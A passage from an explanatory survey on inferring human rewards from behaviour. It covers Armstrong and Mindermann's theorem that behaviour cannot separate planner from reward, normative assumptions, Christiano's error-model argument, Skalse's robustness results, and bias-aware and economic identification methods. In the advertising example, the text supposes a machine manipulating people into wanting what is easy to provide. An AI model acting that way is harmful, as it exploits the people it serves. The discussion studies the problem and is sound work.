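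Simplicity also fails to separate a reward from its opposite, since two sign changes turn $(p,R)$ into $(-p,-R)$. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the two pairs have "comparable complexity". Even so, a difference of only ten bits would favour the shorter pair by about a thousand to one, and which pair is shorter depends on the programming language. "Minimise the cost" might be shorter than "maximise the reward" in a control engineer's language, but that is no evidence about what the teacher wants.

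Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs still have close to the minimum complexity when the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest could still meet that requirement.

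Parts of the argument are only semi-formal. Complexity depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the basic operations, such as changing a sign or searching for a maximum, have short programs, but how short they must be is a matter of judgement.

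The other informal part is the claim that a "reasonable" pair, one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. This is a conjecture, and the main evidence for it is that human biases are very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce that difference, and a correct decomposition would have to specify how much of each price was due to bias. Simplicity would still fail to single out the reasonable pair if the conjecture were false, because that pair would then be within a few bits of the degenerate ones, and the choice of language would again determine which was simplest.

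### Why more environments don't help

Breaking the switch was informative when the learner knew that the teacher was entropy-regularised, because a teacher who chose evenly between the two dead actions had to prefer state 2 and not care about switching. Now suppose the learner doesn't know whether the teacher favours better or worse actions. A teacher with the opposite reward who favours worse actions, by the same softmax formula with the sign reversed, also chooses evenly once the switch is broken. The two teachers behave identically in every other environment too, because $-p(-R)=p(R)$ holds whatever the dynamics. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this as a third kind of ambiguity, in addition to the representational and experimental kinds that Amin and Singh distinguished.

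Advertising is a more practical example. Suppose a person ignores a product, sees a manipulative advertisement and then buys it. The person may have acted rationally throughout, with a reward that favours the product after the advertisement. Or the reward may never have changed, and the advertisement disabled the planner. Both explanations fit the behaviour, and showing the advertisement to more people would not settle which is right. A machine that gives even a small probability to the first explanation may find it worthwhile to manipulate people into wanting something that is very easy to provide.

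### Assumptions that people share

People constantly infer one another's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Anyone who sees a man pushing at a door marked "pull" will assume that he wants to get through it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their result also applies to human observers, so people must share some assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, because the assumptions concern what counts as roughly rational and which rewards are likely. They compare the result to David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is.

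The theorem doesn't establish how many such assumptions a learner needs, but even a modest one can exclude many explanations. Suppose the learner assumes only that teachers do better by their own reward than they would by acting at random. This excludes the anti-greedy pair. It also excludes the indifferent pair, since all policies do equally well under a reward of zero. And it excludes at least one explanation from every opposite pair, because a policy that does better than chance under $R$ does worse than chance under $-R$. It doesn't exclude the greedy pair, which makes the teacher perfect, but further assuming that the reward depends only on the state would. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a learner with a few such assumptions could infer the rest from data.

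People sometimes disagree about how to explain behaviour and which choices are rational, which makes human agreement a weaker foundation in those cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study that found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour. In another experiment, people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A learner could ask the teacher which actions were mistakes, but the answers may depend on something as trivial as the order of the questions. The answers are also behaviour, so taking them at face value requires the sensible but still normative assumption that the teacher is sincere and knows its own mind.

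A learner might also look for evidence in the teacher's internal reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and only one of the 990 hands Bob could have beats hers. Bob has been betting very confidently, but Alice calls. She may want the money and think Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has the stronger hand. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two rewards are exact opposites. Someone who could read the algorithm in her head could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

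This evidence can distinguish between explanations that the call alone can't. But using it requires knowing that some variable in the algorithm represents "Bob's confidence", and the variables in a brain aren't labeled. In practice it would be easier to watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. That would work because observers already assume that people who know the cards usually get the result they want.

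### Unlimited data

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He calls this the *easy goal inference problem* because it removes every difficulty of collecting and processing data, but he still considers it wide open.

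His reason is that making a model's predictions more accurate, the usual way to improve it, stops helping when the learner needs to distinguish the person's mistakes from their good decisions. A perfect model of a chess player predicts the player's blunders along with the good moves. To play better than this person, a learner needs to know which moves are blunders, and it can work that out from the rules of chess because they define winning. No such rules exist for designing a city, so the learner needs another source for its error model, its account of the person's mistakes. Christiano writes that "the error model isn't an afterthought", because it determines which parts of the behaviour the learner should keep and which it should discard. The learner can't use predictive accuracy to choose between error models that predict the same behaviour.

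He also doubts that cognitive science will supply the missing account. If researchers found a principled answer to what the human brain optimises, he thinks it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a machine to pursue for them. They might also conclude that the question has no definite answer.

Christiano accepts that the problem is solvable in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act nearly rationally and a simple error model is approximately right. This explains how route-planning systems can improve on individual drivers despite the theorems. Their builders assume that drivers want to arrive soon and safely, which few people would dispute. His argument also matters less for a learner that only has to match the teacher, since it can copy the teacher's mistakes too.

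### A model that is nearly right

Since no behavioural model captures people completely, it matters a great deal whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Skalse gives exact conditions. Let $f$ be the model that the learner assumes and $g$ the way the teacher really acts. The teacher has reward $R^*$, so the learner sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and settles on some reward $R_H$ with $f(R_H)=g(R^*)$. The model $f$ tolerates this error if it meets three requirements:

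- Whenever $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$, the rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent for the learner's purpose.
- The teacher never produces a policy that would be impossible under $f$.
- The learner would also have found an equivalent reward if $f$ had been correct. (This excludes cases in which the teacher's quirks happen to cancel a flaw in the model.)

Two rewards can be called equivalent if they rank all policies the same way or, by a weaker standard, if they have the same optimal policies. The table gives Skalse's results for both standards, omitting a trivial exception with one state and two actions.

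| Model the learner assumes | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking must be right | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | The wrong amount of noise | Any teacher who gives every action some probability and the best actions the most |
| Entropy-regularised | The wrong amount of noise | No simple description |

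Assuming the wrong amount of noise is harmless because it only changes the scale of the recovered reward, but confusing the two noisy models can make the learner prefer the worse option. For example, an earlier section described a fork with one road on the left and ten on the right. If each road on the right is worse than the left one by 1, an entropy-regularised driver with an entropy weight of 1 goes right with odds of $10e^{-1}$ to 1, or 79% of the time, because the entropy bonus from having ten roads outweighs their lower reward. A learner that assumes the driver is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the roads on the right are *better* by 1.3. If it then plans the best route under that reward, it will always take one of the worse roads on the right.

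These conditions are strict, since a model could be slightly wrong in other ways and still give a reward that is only slightly wrong. Skalse therefore also measures the size of the error, using a distance between rewards that is 0 when they rank policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in reverse. He proves that small errors in the policy guarantee small errors in the reward exactly when distant rewards always produce clearly different policies. No continuous behavioural model meets this condition, and both noisy models are continuous.

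This problem is less serious than it sounds, because, as Skalse notes, the proof only shows that it arises for rewards very close to zero. Suppose a teacher with a temperature of 1 values one action over another by only 0.01. It picks that action 50.25% of the time, while a teacher with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the policy therefore reverses the inferred preference, but such a teacher hardly cares which action it takes. One could avoid these cases by considering only rewards above some minimum size.

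Errors in the discount factor or the dynamics are harder to dismiss. Skalse proves that if the learner has either of them even slightly wrong, the distance cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, where the recovered reward is nearly unrelated to the true one. Suppose a teacher with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses between a prize worth 90.5 now and one worth 100 a step later. The later prize is worth 90 to the teacher now, so the teacher prefers the immediate one by 0.5. A learner can infer this difference from how often the teacher chooses each prize. If the learner knows that the later prize is worth 100 but assumes a discount factor of 0.89, it values that prize at 89 now and concludes that the immediate one is worth 89.5. When somebody later uses this estimate with the correct factor of 0.9, the later prize wrongly looks better by 0.5.

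The estimate shifts so much here because the prizes are large. If neither had been worth more than 10, the same mistake would have shifted it by at most 0.1. The theorem allows rewards of any size, so, like the theorems on transfer, it describes a worst case that would be less severe with a plausible limit on rewards. But discount factors are difficult to measure, and Skalse observes that reinforcement learning researchers usually choose them somewhat arbitrarily.

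A learner can also be wrong about which options the teacher had. According to Skalse, Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that this error is sometimes catastrophic. An infant in the lamp experiment would make this error by overlooking the blanket.

### Procrastinators and people with false beliefs

One way to reduce these errors is to build known human biases into the model. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). Their learner uses Bayes' rule to infer a person's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann credit this work with showing how a learner that treats mistakes as random noise goes wrong when a person repeats the same suboptimal action.

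Procrastination shows the problem. Suppose a report would take an effort of 4 today, and the effort grows by 0.4 for each day of delay. A Boltzmann-rational person with a temperature of 1 who wants the report done would put it off on about 40% of days, while one who doesn't care about it would put it off on about 98%. If the person does no work for five days, a learner that assumes this model will favour "doesn't care" over "wants it done" by about 90 to 1. If the person then writes the report on the last evening, the learner can only explain the delay as a series of unlikely random choices.

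Now suppose the person counts everything after today at half its value. Working today feels like an effort of 4. Working tomorrow would take 4.4 but feels like 2.2, and working the day after feels like 2.4. So the person sincerely plans to start tomorrow, and makes the same plan again the next day. A learner that allows for this bias can accept that the person wants the report done.

False beliefs require a similar correction. If someone walks past an open café to one that closed last week, a learner that assumes they knew about the closure may conclude that they dislike coffee. Evans and colleagues let the learner infer both what the person believed and what they wanted. They also asked human participants to explain the same kinds of choices, and the participants attributed them to systematic errors, as the model did. This supports the view that people share assumptions about one another's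 mistakes, though it doesn't show that those assumptions are right.

A learner could instead learn the biases from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), using a flexible planner that the learner trains. They needed extra assumptions to avoid the degenerate pairs. One version learned the planner from tasks where the reward was already known. Another started with a noisily rational planner and adapted it to the teacher's behaviour, hoping that the teacher's true planner was similar. According to Skalse, they concluded that the approach faces significant practical challenges. Known rewards provide outside evidence, but they help only if the teacher makes the same kinds of mistakes in tasks where the reward is unknown. This may not hold, since someone who plans carefully in one task may procrastinate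 in another.

Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan tested many models of bias from psychology in *Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference* (2021). They confirmed that a wrong model of the teacher's behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves. They also found that a biased teacher can reveal more about the reward than a rational one, provided the learner models the bias correctly.

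A small example shows how this is possible. A task takes an effort of 4 today and brings a benefit tomorrow, which the learner considers equally likely to be anything from 0 to 16. A rational teacher does the task if the benefit is above 4. A biased teacher, who values tomorrow's benefit at half, does it only if the benefit is above 8. The learner expects the rational teacher to do the task with probability 3/4, so that teacher's choice provides 0.81 bits of information on average. For the biased teacher the probability is 1/2, so the choice provides 1 bit. But if the benefit is 6 and the biased teacher declines, a learner that thinks the teacher is rational will wrongly conclude that the benefit is below 4.

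### Beliefs and preferences

Economists have long known that choices don't determine preferences, beliefs and patience all at once. In the two-state world, a teacher's policy consists of only two independent probabilities, but explaining it takes four rewards, a discount factor and four probabilities for where the teacher thinks each action leads. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true dynamics. Researchers can then estimate the beliefs from recorded transitions and concentrate on the reward. Methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without a model of the environment, implicitly make the same assumption. If a person's beliefs are wrong, these methods attribute the effects of those beliefs to the person's preferences.

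When the reward is known, the same reasoning can be used to infer the teacher's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that servers care only about winning the game. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer how the servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. They attribute the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. This kind of assumption about the reward is much safer for a tennis professional than for someone choosing a career.

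Patience is just as hard to separate from preferences. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) builds on earlier proofs that choices alone can't separate the discount factor from current payoffs, and gives conditions on the payoffs under which they can. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) considers people like the procrastinator above, who multiply the value of a reward $t$ days away by $\beta\delta^t$, where $\delta$ is the discount factor and $\beta<1$ is an extra penalty for anything that isn't immediate. The paper uses exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that some observed circumstance doesn't affect current utility.

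To see how such a restriction helps, suppose a bonus for finishing a task raises the log-odds of working by 10 if it arrives at once, by 4.5 if it arrives tomorrow and by 4.05 if it arrives the day after. If the date of payment doesn't affect how pleasant the work is, then $\delta=4.05/4.5=0.9$, and since $10\beta\delta=4.5$, $\beta=0.5$. The paper also shows that once $\beta$ and $\delta$ are known, one can find unique utilities that explain the choices. But if people enjoy the work more when they expect quick payment, the calculation counts some of that enjoyment as impatience.

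*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) goes further and allows the beliefs themselves to be wrong. It studies people who find it costly to learn about their options and decide how much attention to pay. In its simplest case, which has no hidden differences in taste, a researcher can identify one component of utility and the cost of information from choices under weak assumptions, even if people start with false beliefs that the researcher doesn't know. Without knowing those beliefs, the researcher can identify only some features of the other component. If outside evidence supplies the rest, the researcher can then infer the beliefs from the choices too.

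This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the model fixes most of the planner in advance. It assumes that people choose as well as possible given how much effort attention takes, so it treats an overlooked option as a sign that looking would have taken a lot of effort. If a person overlooked the option for another reason, such as never having thought to look, the researcher would get a precise but wrong estimate of that effort.
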